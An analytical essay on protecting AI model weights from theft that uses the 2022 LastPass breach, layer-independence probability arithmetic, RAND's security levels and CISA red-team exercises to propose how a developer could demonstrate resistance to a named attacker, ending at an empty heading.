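An assessor who checked this developer's controls one by one could pass them all. Contractors have no access to the weights. Only an automated account can read the backups, which are encrypted with a key held in a key management system. But contractors can change what that account does. One team may manage contractors' permissions and another the backups, leaving nobody responsible for noticing this.

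Combinations are also hard to review because there are so many. A list of 100 controls requires 100 separate checks but contains 4,950 pairs, and many chains involve more than two controls. The defender can break a chain by removing any one of its prerequisites, but has to do this for every route to the weights.

Cynthia Phillips and Laura Painton Swiler proposed using a computer to find the routes in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998), one of the founding papers on attack graphs. Their method takes a database of common attacks broken into small steps, a description of the network and a profile of the attacker. It matches these to build a graph, in which each link has a chance of success or a cost to the attacker. A standard shortest-path algorithm can then find the attacker's best route. (The chances along a route multiply, so the program can add up their negative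 logarithms and look for the smallest total.)

Drawing such graphs by hand is tedious for a large organisation. Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and colleagues review methods for generating them automatically in *Survey: Automatic generation of attack trees and attack graphs* (2024). But a program can only find routes through systems somebody has described to it. If an engineer sometimes works from a home computer that isn't in the company's inventory, the graph will leave out every route through that computer.

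### LastPass: from a developer's laptop to the customer backups

LastPass sells a password manager, which stores each customer's passwords in an encrypted vault. In 2022, attackers copied a backup of its customer database after two incidents that began within about a day of each other. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, later fined the company's UK business £1,228,283. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) describes the attack in detail, based mostly on what LastPass and its lawyers told it.

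LastPass kept the backups in Amazon's cloud storage. To download a readable copy, an attacker needed three things:

- an access key for the cloud storage;
- the key that encrypted the backups, which LastPass kept in encrypted form in a source code repository;
- a decryption key to unlock that encrypted key.

LastPass said in a statement quoted by MyTechDecisions that the decryption keys were available from only two places. One was a secured system that coordinated backups. The other was a restricted set of folders, which four engineers could open, in the company's own password manager.

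The attackers began with a software developer's company laptop. Nobody knows how they got in, because they covered their tracks and a scheduled system upgrade happened at about the same time. They waited for the developer to log in with multifactor authentication and then used the authenticated connection. They took 14 of about 200 source code repositories, along with the encrypted backup key. An automated alert exposed them on August 11, when they used the developer's account to try commands it had no permission to run.

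LastPass opened a formal investigation the next day. It replaced the passwords and keys that had been readable in the stolen code, and between August 16 and 18 it replaced the access keys for the cloud storage. It didn't initially replace the encrypted backup key, because it believed the attackers couldn't decrypt it.

Also on August 12, an attacker broke into the home computer of one of the four engineers. The engineer had an old version of Plex, a media streaming program, with a flaw that RAND says the vendor had fixed more than two years earlier. The attacker installed a keylogger, which records keystrokes, and captured the engineer's master password. LastPass let employees link their personal and work vaults, so this password opened both.

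The work vault also required a one-time code. The attacker got past this with a stolen cookie, a small file that marked the device as one LastPass already trusted. The vault contained the decryption key and the access key for the cloud storage. With the encrypted key from the first incident, the attacker had everything needed to read the backups.

Amazon's logs show that the attackers copied data between August 19 and September 22. Alberta OIPC (2023), a decision by the Canadian province's privacy commissioner, gives the period as September 8 to 22. The ICO's own dates for the break-in to the work vault also range from August 12 to August 22. These discrepancies make it hard to tell whether the attackers had to return for the new access keys, but the new keys didn't stop the copying.

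The data stolen from LastPass included the email addresses of about 1.6 million people in the UK and the vault contents of about 1.2 million of them. The passwords and notes in the vaults remained encrypted with keys derived from each customer's master password, which LastPass never had.

The ICO saw no evidence that the attackers had decrypted any vaults. However, ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach* reports a claim by ZachXBT, an independent cryptocurrency investigator, that thieves stole $12.38 million from LastPass users over two days in December 2024. Stolen vaults could explain the thefts, but the thieves might have obtained the victims' keys another way.

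#### What did the controls leave uncovered?

LastPass had reasonable controls at almost every stage, but each left something uncovered that the attackers could use.

| Control | What it did | What it didn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Company laptop, secure connection and multifactor authentication for the internal network | Restricted remote access to the network | Work vaults that employees could open over the internet from personal computers |
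| One-time codes for vaults | Made a stolen password insufficient on a new device | A stolen cookie from a trusted device |
| Encryption of the backup key | Made the copy in the stolen code useless by itself | Theft of the decryption key from somewhere else |
| Restricting the decryption key to four engineers | Reduced the number of people an attacker could target | The security of those engineers' home computers |
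| Replacing exposed keys | Disabled credentials stolen in readable form | The encrypted backup key, which LastPass initially considered safe |
| Automated alerts in the cloud | Detected commands outside an account's normal activity | Someone using valid keys in a way that looked normal |
| Encryption with customers' master passwords | Protected the passwords and notes in vaults | Names, email addresses and the addresses of saved websites |

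The three keys gave less protection than three keys stored separately would have, because two of them were in the same vault. After the first incident, the attackers could get everything they still needed by breaking into the vault of any one of four people.

When it announced the fine, the ICO (2025) advised organisations to restrict access to specific user groups where they identify risks. LastPass had done this for the decryption key. Restricting access leaves attackers fewer targets but makes each one more valuable, so the people who keep access need better protection on their computers.

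The ICO criticised LastPass for letting senior staff open work vaults on personal computers and for letting employees link their personal and work vaults. It accepted that banning both practices might not have prevented the theft, since the first incident had begun on a company laptop. Without the link, though, the attacker would have had to stay hidden until the engineer typed the separate work password.

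We don't know whether an auditor had approved these controls. The ICO's notice lists several security certificates that LastPass held when the notice was written, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001:2022, an international standard for managing information security. We can't tell from this list which certificates the company held in August 2022, and the 2022 edition of the ISO standard wasn't published until that October.

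A developer could have a similar gap while appearing to meet much of RAND's SL2 benchmark. RAND prohibits personal use of work devices, but the LastPass engineer did the reverse and used a personal device for work. SL2 also requires staff to use a physical security key for sensitive interactions and to confirm their identity again after a short period, such as 60 seconds. That would make a stolen cookie much less useful. But RAND defines sensitive interactions as access to the weights, code that can access them, or code and settings that affect security. An assessor might not count opening a password manager as one, even if it contains the key to the weights.

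The ICO called the attack highly sophisticated and targeted, although the attackers got into the home computer through an old flaw with a published fix. The operation probably belongs in OC3, but nobody has established how many attackers there were, what their budget was, or even whether the same people carried out both incidents.

### Many routes and repeated attempts

A long route to the weights can look safe because the attacker has to succeed at every step. For example, if a route had five steps and the attacker had a 50% chance at each, the chance of completing it would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

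If an attacker can try 20 independent routes of this kind, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.03125)²⁰, or about 47%. An assessor who examined any one of these routes would still find that it usually fails.

Real routes often share steps. If all 20 routes start with the same step, such as breaking into the office network, the attacker has a 50% chance of getting that far. The remaining four steps of each route are separate, and the chance that at least one route works from there is about 72%, so the overall chance is about 36%. If stronger controls cut the attacker's chance of completing the shared step from 50% to 10%, the overall chance would fall to about 7%.

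Attackers can also retry a failed step. With three independent attempts at each step, the chance of passing it rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the chance of completing a single five-step route rises from 3% to 51%. An attacker with several months can make many more attempts than one with several days, unless the defender notices.

### RAND's independent security layers

RAND mainly counters attackers who combine weaknesses by requiring independent security layers (two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5), each of which should hold even if the others are "completely undermined". Reviewers, including red teams, must test each layer separately and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system's security.

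This rule is strict. If each layer independently has a 10% chance of failing its test, at least one of four layers will fail about 34% of the time, and at least one of eight about 57% of the time. A developer could therefore fail the review even though an attacker would very rarely get through every layer. But if reviewers excused a broken layer because the others still held, a developer at SL3 could pass with only one working layer, and a single zero-day might defeat that layer.

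RAND lets the security team decide which defences count as layers. At SL3, one layer could be a server that runs the model but never releases the weights, and the other could be a separate network device that limits how much data can leave. The network device should still prevent a bulk transfer if an attacker takes over the server, and the server should still withhold the weights if the network device fails.

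#### One cause that defeats every layer

The benefit of adding layers depends heavily on whether they can fail for the same reason. Suppose each of four layers fails against a certain attacker 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all four will fail together once in 10,000 times (0.1⁴).

Now suppose all four layers rely on the same identity system, which checks who is logging in and what they may do. If the attacker has a 2% chance of taking over that system and switching off every layer, the chance of total failure is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0001, or about 2%. That is roughly 200 times the estimate of 0.0001 for independent layers.

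| Number of layers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with a 2% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 in 100 | 3.0% |
| Four | 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% |
| Eight | 1 in 100 million | 2.0% |

When the layers all depend on the same identity system, going from four layers to eight barely reduces the risk. Reducing the chance of an identity system takeover from 2% to 0.2% would cut the risk for four layers to about 0.2%. A developer in this position should spend on securing the identity system rather than on adding layers.

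The signing key stolen from Microsoft was a shared cause of this kind, because it let the attackers into email accounts no matter how strong the users' passwords were.

### How could an assessor verify independence?

Testing each layer separately can miss a shared cause of failure, because the results can look nearly the same as those for independent layers. In the example, each layer fails 10% of the time without the shared cause and 11.8% of the time with it. A tester would need a great many attempts to detect that difference, so looking for the shared cause directly is much quicker.

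RAND's definition suggests testing the network device in the SL3 example by assuming that the server is "completely undermined" and giving the testers full control of it. This should include its administrators' accounts and any keys stored on it. If one of those accounts can also change the limit on the network device, the layers aren't independent. Testers given only an ordinary account on the server might miss this.

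The assessor can also list what each layer depends on and look for overlaps. The answers below are invented, but the arrangement they describe could easily arise.

| Question | Server that runs the model | Device that limits outgoing data | Possible shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it? | The research computing team | The network team | A manager with administrator rights in both teams |
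| How do they log in? | Company login system | Company login system | Takeover of the login system |
| What software does it use? | Vendor A's product, with OpenSSL | Vendor B's product, with OpenSSL | A flaw in OpenSSL |
| Who can restore access in an emergency? | The IT help desk | The IT help desk | An attacker who deceives the help desk |
| Where do its alerts go? | The security team's mailbox | The security team's mailbox | Nobody reads the mailbox |

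#### Identity systems

Some measures that improve overall security also make layers less independent. RAND's SL1 benchmark recommends single sign-on, which lets staff use one login for many systems. This gives attackers fewer login pages to target and makes it easier for the company to cut off a departing employee's access. But an attacker who controls the login system may be able to get through every layer that relies on it. If an action requires approval from two people, the attacker could also use both of their accounts to approve it.

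A developer could keep single sign-on for most work and use separate accounts and physical security keys to administer one of the layers. The assessor would then need to check how staff replace a lost key. If the main login system can issue a replacement, the layers still share a cause of failure.

#### Administrators

Two layers can fail together without an attack on the login system if one administrator can reconfigure both. That administrator could switch them off, or an attacker could steal the administrator's account and do the same. At LastPass, the engineer's vault contained two keys that were supposed to be separate obstacles.

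Some controls at RAND's higher security levels reduce this risk. SL4 requires a delay (for example, at least 24 hours) before staff can approve changes to the code that controls access to the weights. RAND says the delay is meant to prevent an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers from proposing and approving a malicious change overnight. SL5 prohibits any system for recovering lost keys to the weights, so attackers have no recovery system to exploit, but a company that loses the key permanently loses the data.

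#### Vendors

Products from two vendors may not be independent, because they may contain the same code. Many products, for example, use OpenSSL to encrypt internet connections. In 2024, RAND counted 21 high-severity flaws reported in OpenSSL over nine years. If both layers use it, one zero-day might defeat both.

The SL5 benchmark allows outside software and hardware only from extremely reliable sources. This should reduce the chance that a vendor is malicious or careless, but it could leave a developer with so few approved vendors that several layers of security must rely on the same one. An assessor would need to know both who sells each product and which components it contains.

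#### Keys split into two parts

Some LastPass customers had a similar problem with a key that appeared to provide two layers of protection. These companies let employees open their LastPass vaults through the company's own login system instead of with a master password. LastPass protected each of these vaults with a hidden password made from two parts, but the attackers found one part unprotected in the stolen backups (Palant, 2023, *LastPass breach update*).

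The customer's company held the other part. But Palant, a security researcher, relayed Chaim Sanders's finding that this part was the same for everyone at the company and that any employee could easily extract it. An attacker with the backups therefore needed to compromise only one employee to decrypt everyone else's vaults.

Suppose a company has 200 employees, each with an independent 1% chance of being hacked in a given year. The chance that an attacker gets the second half of the key from at least one of them that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. An assessor who confirmed that LastPass and the customer each held half of the key would have been right, but would have greatly overestimated the protection.

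The backups also contained data on multifactor authentication, according to Dark Reading's *LastPass DevOps Engineer Targeted for Cloud Decryption Keys in Latest Breach Revelation* (2023). Even without that data, a second factor at login doesn't protect a vault that attackers have already copied, because they can guess the master password on their own computers without logging in. Even for customers who used a second factor, the master password was the only layer of protection against the people who stole the backups.

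#### How much independence can an assessor establish?

An assessor can prove that two layers are dependent by finding one shared cause of failure, but if they find none, the layers may still share a flaw that nobody has discovered. This limits how far anyone can trust the very small probabilities that come from multiplying the layers' failure rates. To claim that four layers will all fail only once in 10,000 attacks, a developer would need good evidence that the chance of a shared failure is well below 0.01%. That evidence would be hard to get for a login system that hundreds of people use every day.

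A second layer still removes much of the risk, even when it is far from independent of the first. In the example with a 2% shared cause, a single layer fails 11.8% of the time and two layers fail together 3% of the time, a reduction of about three-quarters.

### Detecting the attacker at each step

A long chain also helps the defender, because the attacker could make a noticeable mistake at any step. If each of five steps has an independent 20% chance of exposing the attacker, the overall chance of exposure is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

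Detection is particularly useful against repeated attempts. In the earlier example, an attacker with three attempts at each of five steps had a 51% chance of completing the route. If the defender has a 20% chance of noticing each failed attempt, and permanently shuts the attacker out after noticing one, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 29%.

Several of RAND's SL3 measures aim to catch an intruder during an attack, including automated searches for unusual activity, frequent checks for signs of a break-in, and decoys such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server. RAND acknowledges that many experts consider decoys ineffective, and an attacker who already knows where the real weights are has little reason to access a decoy.

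The chances of detection at each step may not be independent either. An attacker who is good at hiding will probably be hard to notice at every step, and all the alerts may go to the same people. Some steps may also happen where the defender can't see them. LastPass didn't manage the engineer's home computer, so it had no reliable way to detect the keylogger there.

LastPass detected the first incident quickly but had trouble working out what the attackers could do next. Investigators didn't at first realise that the two incidents were related because the attackers used different methods in each, according to Packet Storm's *LastPass Says Employee's Home Computer Was Hacked And Corporate Vault Stolen*, a reposted press article.

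An attack graph might have helped the investigators at this point. It would have shown that someone with the encrypted backup key still needed the decryption key, which four engineers could get. Checking every computer those engineers used for work might have exposed the keylogger before the copying began on August 19. This is easier to see in hindsight, and the company had only about a week.

The second set of alerts came too late to prevent the theft. The attackers imitated the engineer's normal activity, and the cloud service didn't raise an alert until October 15, 23 days after the copying had ended. Staff then sent it to a mailing list whose members, except for one LastPass employee, all worked for a sister company. According to the ICO, confusion over who was responsible kept the LastPass security team from learning of the alert for another 18 days.

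The LastPass attackers took up to five weeks to copy the backups, but an AI developer might have only minutes to interrupt the copying of its weights. The developer would therefore have to catch the attacker at an earlier step or already have a limit in place that slows the copying.

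## What would count as demonstrated resistance to a named attacker?

A developer demonstrates resistance by letting people with about the same means as the named attacker try to steal its weights and stopping them often enough to support a stated probability. The resulting claim has four parameters: attacker, effort, period and probability. If the developer leaves one out, its customers and regulators will each assume a different value for it.

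### The four parameters

- Attacker: the skills, equipment and starting position of the people who want the weights.
- Effort: the staff, money and working time they spend on this particular target.
- Period: how long the weights have to stay safe.
- Probability: the chance that nobody steals them during that period.

RAND defines each class of attacking operation by the attacker, the effort and the length of a single operation. But a developer may need to protect a model for years, and several groups may attack it in that time.

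If six OC3 groups attack independently over two years, a developer with a 90% chance of stopping each one has only about a 53% chance of stopping them all. To have a 90% chance of stopping all six, it would have to keep each group's chance of success below about 1.7%. Claiming a 90% chance of stopping one OC3 attack is therefore much weaker than claiming a 90% chance of keeping all OC3 attackers out for two years.

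RAND's definition of SL5 gives no time period or probability. A more definite version might say that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80–90% chance of failing over two years. A sceptic could then dispute that specific claim by arguing that nobody can protect a file in constant use that well for that long.

Even this version doesn't define the attacker's effort clearly enough. "Top priority" could mean one of China's three most important cyber operations that year, or one of the Chinese state's three main goals, alongside its own survival. China would presumably spend far more on the latter. RAND's OC5 class fits the first reading better, because it covers a handful of operations rather than a state's overall goals. A system that meets SL5 could still fail against a larger effort.

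Developers' own claims have similar gaps. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a policy of evaluating whether it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The policy listed the attackers in some detail, including organised criminals, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but "highly" and "most" don't specify how much protection is required or against what share of attackers. The reviewers criticised Anthropic for setting no measurable threshold for protection and giving only a vague estimate of the resources it should devote to containment.

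| Claim | Attacker | Effort | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3, as RAND defines it | Crime syndicates or insiders | Up to ten professionals, several months and $1 million | Not stated | "Likely" |
| SL5, as RAND defines it | The most capable states | Up to 1,000 people, years and $1 billion | Not stated | "Most" operations, as a plausible claim |
| Anthropic's policy, as quoted in 2025 | A list of groups | Not stated in the quoted passage | Not stated | "Highly protected" against "most" attempts |
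| SL5 with the gaps filled in | China | One of its top three cyber operations of the year | Two years | 80–90% |

Formal schemes of security levels also tend to treat security as the enforcement of a policy. Suppose a developer's policy allows only 20 people to copy the weights, and the developer enforces it perfectly. If the policy doesn't cover the backup software, which also makes copies, the backups stay exposed, but an auditor will find no breach. To find this omission, someone has to ignore the policy and look for any way to get the weights.

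### The tests in RAND's own lists

RAND's benchmarks include some attempts of this kind. They begin with penetration tests, in which specialists look for flaws and try to exploit them, and later add red teams.

| Level | Who does the testing | What the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | The developer's security team | A search for flaws at least once a year |
| SL2 | An accredited outside organisation | A review and penetration test before anyone considers the system secure |
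| SL3 | An elite outside team, as well as the developer's own staff | Well-funded attacks with knowledge of the design and code, and tests of physical security |
| SL4 | An outside team with a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services | Attempts to break into the protected site and to get information out of it |
| SL5 | A dedicated group of top specialists | A continuing search for zero-days and other flaws that might affect the system |

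The outside team at SL3 gets employee credentials so that it can test what an insider could do, and it can request any other access or information that would help it test other parts of the system. A criminal group wouldn't normally start with all this, but Nevo and colleagues advise developers at SL3 to assume that attackers have unexpected access or have studied the system for longer than the people who built it. Giving the testers the design saves them months of research that a real attacker might do.

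At SL4, testers begin on the server that holds the weights and look for inventive ways to get information out. The developer also places software inside the protected area that constantly tries to copy itself and contact a server on the internet. Some people call this blue-dye testing, presumably after the dye plumbers use to find leaks. These tests cover only the last step of an attack, getting information out, so they can find weaknesses there even if nobody has yet found a way in.

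#### Holding a test and passing it

A developer completes the SL3 list by "implementing" its controls, one of which is advanced red-teaming. If the developer hires an excellent red team and the team steals the weights in three days, has the developer implemented that control?

If implementing the item means only holding the test, a developer that fails the test can still tick the item and may complete the SL3 list, even though the result shows that it doesn't meet the definition of SL3. If implementing the item means passing the test, a complete list includes some evidence of resistance and is considerably more useful.

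RAND's wording supports different answers at different levels. The SL2 entry requires a test before anyone considers the system secure, but doesn't specify a result. At SL3, reviewers treat the failure of one independent security layer as a failure of the system's overall security, which suggests that the developer has to pass. At SL4, the team that tries to get information out must also address the routes it finds, which suggests that a developer can fail at first and then fix the problem, though the entry doesn't require a second test of the fix.

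RAND also doesn't specify how many people, weeks or dollars the SL3 test requires. It asks only for an "elite" team and "substantial" funding. A developer could pay two good testers for two weeks, or 4 person-weeks of work, and call that substantial. An OC3 operation can have ten people for several months, which is about 160 person-weeks if "several months" means 16 weeks.

An assessor who finds "red-teaming: yes" on a checklist should therefore ask for the report. It should show when the test took place, how much effort it took, what the red team started with, how far the team got, and whether anyone repeated the successful attacks after the developer fixed the flaws.

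### What happens when skilled teams attack real organisations

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, runs a red team and publishes some of the results. In three tests it described in 2023 and 2024, the team got far into organisations that had security staff and established controls, though the controls varied in quality.

#### A mature organisation that noticed nothing

In 2022, a large critical infrastructure organisation with sites in several places asked CISA to test its security. CISA (2023) described it as having a "mature cyber posture", but CISA's red team gained lasting access to the organisation's network and moved between sites.

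The team's targets included what CISA calls sensitive business systems. It reached systems next to them, but a multifactor authentication prompt kept it out of one, and the test ended before it could carry out a workable plan for getting into a second. The organisation detected none of this, even when the team tried to provoke a response. These details come from CISA's summary, which the American Hospital Association reproduced in *CISA Red Team Shares Key Findings to Improve Monitoring and Hardening* (2023).

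The organisation kept the team out of its sensitive systems, but it failed completely on whether anyone would have noticed a real intruder. The team might also have entered the second system if the test had lasted a few more weeks. An AI developer in the same position would have to mention the unfinished plan in an honest report, because an OC3 attacker would not be limited to the length of a test.

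#### A federal agency over eight months

In early 2023, CISA began testing a federal civilian agency under a programme called SILENTSHIELD. In these assessments, the red team gives no notice, imitates a long-running state operation, and measures how long an attacker could remain in the network. It then works directly with the organisation, according to CISA's advisory.

CISA's red-team test of a federal agency lasted eight months (Security Boulevard, *Response to CISA Advisory (AA24-193A)*, 2024), and the agency didn't notice the team for the first five (ITPro, *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*). A four-week test could have shown that the team got in, but not that it could stay unnoticed for five months. This matters for model weights because an intruder with five months can wait for a maintenance window, a careless administrator or a new copy on a less secure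 server.

The agency had inadequate firewalls around its perimeter network, among other weaknesses, so the test doesn't show how a state operation would fare against strong controls. A red team can also imitate a state's methods without having its resources. CISA's staff may lack a foreign intelligence service's stock of zero-days or its agents inside suppliers. The exercise showed that the agency couldn't resist CISA's effort, and a real OC4 operation could have made a greater one.

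#### A way in that an earlier test had left behind

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a red team test that another critical infrastructure organisation requested. The test lasted three months, according to GBHackers' *CISA Details Red Team Assessment Including TTPs & Network Defense* (2024). The red team took over a domain controller, a server that manages logins for a network. It also compromised a control panel for industrial equipment, as CISA (2024) reported when releasing the advisory.

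The team got in through a web shell, a program on a web server that lets someone run commands remotely. According to WaterISAC's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), a third party had left it there after an earlier security assessment. The organisation's records could have listed that assessment as complete even though it had given attackers a way in. A contract for a red-team test should therefore require the testers to list everything they install and someone else to confirm its removal.

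This organisation lacked sufficient technical controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Red Team Exercise Offers Ways to Tighten Infrastructure Cybersecurity*. An auditor would have predicted its failure, so the failure is weak evidence about organisations whose controls pass inspection. The 2022 test is much better evidence about them.

#### Weapon systems with security controls

The Government Accountability Office found the same gap between controls and resistance when it reviewed tests of US weapon systems in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). In one test, two people took an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control of it. Another system gave ordinary users fewer rights than administrators but didn't encrypt its internal communications, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it. An inspector who checked only for separate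 user roles would have missed this flaw.

The GAO also describes a system whose developers had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, so the assessment had hardly made the system more secure. Some officials dismissed test results as unrealistic, which is easier to do if nobody has agreed beforehand on what a realistic attacker may do.

### Choosing the attacker from intelligence

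European financial regulators have a method for agreeing on what counts as demonstrated resistance to a named attacker. Under TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018, a specialist firm studies a bank and works out which groups are likely to attack it, what they want and how they operate. A red team uses the firm's report to write attack scenarios, then carries them out on the bank's live systems. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so its defenders respond as they would to a real intrusion.

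A threat report defines an attacker more specifically than RAND's classes do. Ten professionals with $1 million could attack in many ways, and the report narrows these to the methods a known group has used against similar targets. An AI developer could ask which criminal groups break into cloud services or recruit employees at technology companies.

Intelligence is limited because it mostly describes past attacks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on the risks of publishing model weights, similarly describes existing frameworks for analysing adversaries' behaviour as well developed but "restrictively retrospective". There are few known thefts of model weights to learn from, and a group that has only stolen customer data might work quite differently if it tried to steal a model.

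A sensible compromise would base the attacker's resources on RAND's description and use threat intelligence to choose some of the methods. The red team should also be free to try others, because a test limited to the methods in the threat report would measure resistance only to past attacks.

TIBER-EU tests are meant to show a bank its strengths and weaknesses, and they don't produce a pass or a fail. This probably makes banks more willing to accept an aggressive test. A developer that wants to claim resistance to OC3 needs a test with a pass criterion.

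### The 2026 proposal for red-team specifications

No common standard yet specifies how large or aggressive a test should be for each of RAND's classes. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing one. This agenda for the field draws on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. The experts ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness, but did not include the topic among their ten most important priorities.

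According to Gekker and colleagues, developers can generally buy red-teaming that simulates OC3 and some OC4 attackers, though it is often expensive. No commercial service can fully simulate OC5. They also write that organisations often give red teams too few resources, forbid important methods of attack or have no way to make anyone fix the flaws the teams find. A developer can then pass the test and gain a false sense of security.

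The proposed specifications would state:

- the size and expertise of the team, the length of the test and the team's budget;
- what the team has at the start, such as access to internal code;
- which methods it may use, including malware, deception of staff, human intelligence and physical entry;
- how quickly the developer must fix what the team finds, for example within two weeks for urgent flaws and four weeks for other serious ones;
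- how the team will retest the fixes, and what happens to weaknesses that it noticed but couldn't exploit in time.

A red team standing in for an OC5 attacker would receive advantages to make up for the resources it lacks. The developer might give it an insider's credentials, physical access to buildings, full knowledge of the system and a position on the network that a real attacker would need a zero-day to reach. This is a reasonable way to test the inner defences against a powerful attacker. It can't show how likely such an attacker is to obtain those advantages, so the overall probability of a successful attack remains partly unknown.

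Gekker and colleagues also want the specifications to cover weaknesses specific to AI companies, such as those in the servers that run models and in the storage of training data and saved model versions. They suggest finding out whether an attacker who takes over a developer's internal AI tools could work faster with them. This requires a red team with expertise in AI systems as well as conventional hacking.

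The agenda also recommends red-teaming by governments, which can draw on secret intelligence about real attackers. It calls for research into whether security assessments work, by checking whether different assessors reach the same result and whether organisations that score well have fewer incidents. Without such research, even a detailed specification would rest on the judgement of the people who wrote it.

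#### Who would benefit?

Three of the authors, Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits to AI developers and governments. Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it and own shares. The authors disclose that Irregular could benefit financially from several of the recommendations, including the one on red-teaming, and that its researchers helped design the interviews and workshop.

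RAND gave the disclosure to peer reviewers, who had no financial interest in the organisations affected, and asked them to look for bias. This is a useful safeguard, but the field is small. Lahav also co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on model weights, when Irregular was called Pattern Labs, so some of the people who helped define the security levels are now proposing how to test them.

The claim that developers underfund their red teams deserves some caution, because Irregular would gain if they spent more. The admission that no commercial service can fully simulate OC5 is more convincing, because it describes a limit on what companies like Irregular can sell.

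### A possible test for OC3

The table specifies one possible test against OC3. The test has two parts because OC3 includes both criminal groups and insiders. The figures in RAND's definition limit some of the choices in the test, and the others are judgements that a developer and an assessor could reasonably change.

| Item | Outside group | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Ten experienced testers, including people who know AI systems | One tester, with technical advice from one other |
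| Length | 16 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Spending apart from pay | $360,000 | $10,000 |
| Starting access | Design documents and code. After four weeks, an ordinary employee's account and laptop if the team has no foothold | A researcher's account, laptop, building pass and normal permissions |
| Goal | Get at least 10% of a dummy set of weights, in readable form, to a server outside the company | The same |
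| Stopping rule | The team reaches the goal or uses up its 16 weeks | The tester reaches the goal or uses up the 8 weeks |
| Pass criterion | The team doesn't reach the goal, each security layer holds when tested separately, and no workable plan remains unfinished | The same |

#### Budget

The $1 million in RAND's definition of OC3 covers the whole operation. If each member of a criminal group costs $4,000 a week, ten people cost $640,000 over 16 weeks, which leaves $360,000 for equipment, software flaws and bribes.

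A security company would probably charge more for its staff. At $10,000 a week each, the same ten people would cost $1.6 million, and the whole test would cost nearly $2 million. With a total budget of $1 million, the developer could afford only 64 person-weeks after other expenses, or 40% of the work the criminals could do. The specification should therefore fix the number of person-weeks rather than the price. Gekker and colleagues similarly recommend stating the required person-years of expertise separately from the operating budget.

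The team should also have the software a criminal group could buy or steal, including AI tools. Otherwise the testers might accomplish less in 16 weeks than the group they are imitating could.

#### Starting access

A team that starts with no access might spend most of its time on phishing emails. If the team failed to get in, the developer would learn nothing about its own inner defences. The four-week limit avoids this by turning the rest of the exercise into an assumed-breach test, in which the attackers receive a foothold and find out what they can reach from it.

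A real attacker would have to gain that foothold without help, but RAND's experts gave OC3 attackers a more than 80% chance of making useful progress by tricking staff at an ordinary company. A developer that wants credit for a stronger outer defence could ask for repeated tests of it. Either way, the report should state whether the team got in without help.

Some routes are hard to test legally because the developer can't authorise testers to break into computers that belong to its employees or suppliers. Attackers got into LastPass through an engineer's home computer and into Target through a contractor's login. The developer could ask a few employees and suppliers to volunteer, or give the testers a login that an attacker could have stolen from one of them. If it does neither, the test report should list these routes as untested.

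#### Goal

The dummy weights should be a file of random numbers as large as the real model. The developer should store, encrypt and monitor the file like the real weights, give the same people access and keep its purpose from most staff. A red team can then complete the theft without putting a real model on an outside server. If the team finds a route to the real weights first, it should show an independent referee that it could read them, and this should count as reaching the goal.

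The 10% threshold follows RAND's advice to assume that a tenth of the file or less could be enough for a thief. For a 1 TB model, the team would have to extract 100 GB. It could also succeed by taking the encrypted weights and their key separately, since it could then decrypt the weights elsewhere.

A less demanding goal, such as taking over an administrator's account, would make the test cheaper but the result harder to interpret. The developer could say that the account didn't lead to the weights, and the team could say that it would have with more time.

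#### Stopping rule

Detection shouldn't end the test. If the defenders notice the team, they should respond as they would to criminals, and the team should be free to use its remaining time to try another route. A real group that loses its access can try another route too, as Storm-0558 did after Microsoft disabled its stolen key.

The developer will need the right to pause the test if it endangers customers, but the referee should exclude the pause from the 16 weeks and record the reason. If the developer could end the test at will, it could do so just before the team succeeded. The team also shouldn't stop early if it runs out of ideas, since the developer has paid for 16 weeks and a persistent attacker would keep looking.

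Most of the security staff shouldn't know the test is under way. If they do, they may watch the systems more closely than usual, and the result will apply only to periods when they expect an attack.

#### Pass criterion

The referee's verdict should be pass, fail or inconclusive. The developer fails if the team gets the dummy weights out or defeats either of the two independent layers that SL3 requires. Failing the developer for the defeat of a single layer follows RAND's rule.

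At the end of the test, the red team should describe any route that it thinks it could have completed with four more weeks. If the referee agrees, the verdict is inconclusive, and the team gets the extra weeks to try. Under this rule, the organisation that CISA tested in 2022 wouldn't have passed just because the red team had no time to carry out a plan. The verdict is also inconclusive if the developer forbade a method that an OC3 group would probably use and offered no substitute.

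How the developer pays the testers could also affect the result. A company that earns a fixed fee and hopes to be hired again has little reason to embarrass its client. A bonus for reaching the goal would give it a reason to try harder. Someone other than the developer should choose the team, ideally from a list of companies that have already shown they can break into well-defended systems.

A developer that fails the test should fix the flaws, let the team check the fixes, and then undergo a complete new test, preferably by different people. Repeating only the successful attack would show that the developer had closed that route, but the next attacker might use another.

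A developer that passes could state that ten experienced testers with $360,000, the developer's design documents and an employee's account failed to take the weights in 16 weeks, and that an insider failed in eight weeks. This specifies the attacker and the effort, but doesn't yet show how likely the developer is to stop such an attack. A developer that stops only half of them would still have an even chance of stopping any one.

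## How much does it prove when a test attack fails?

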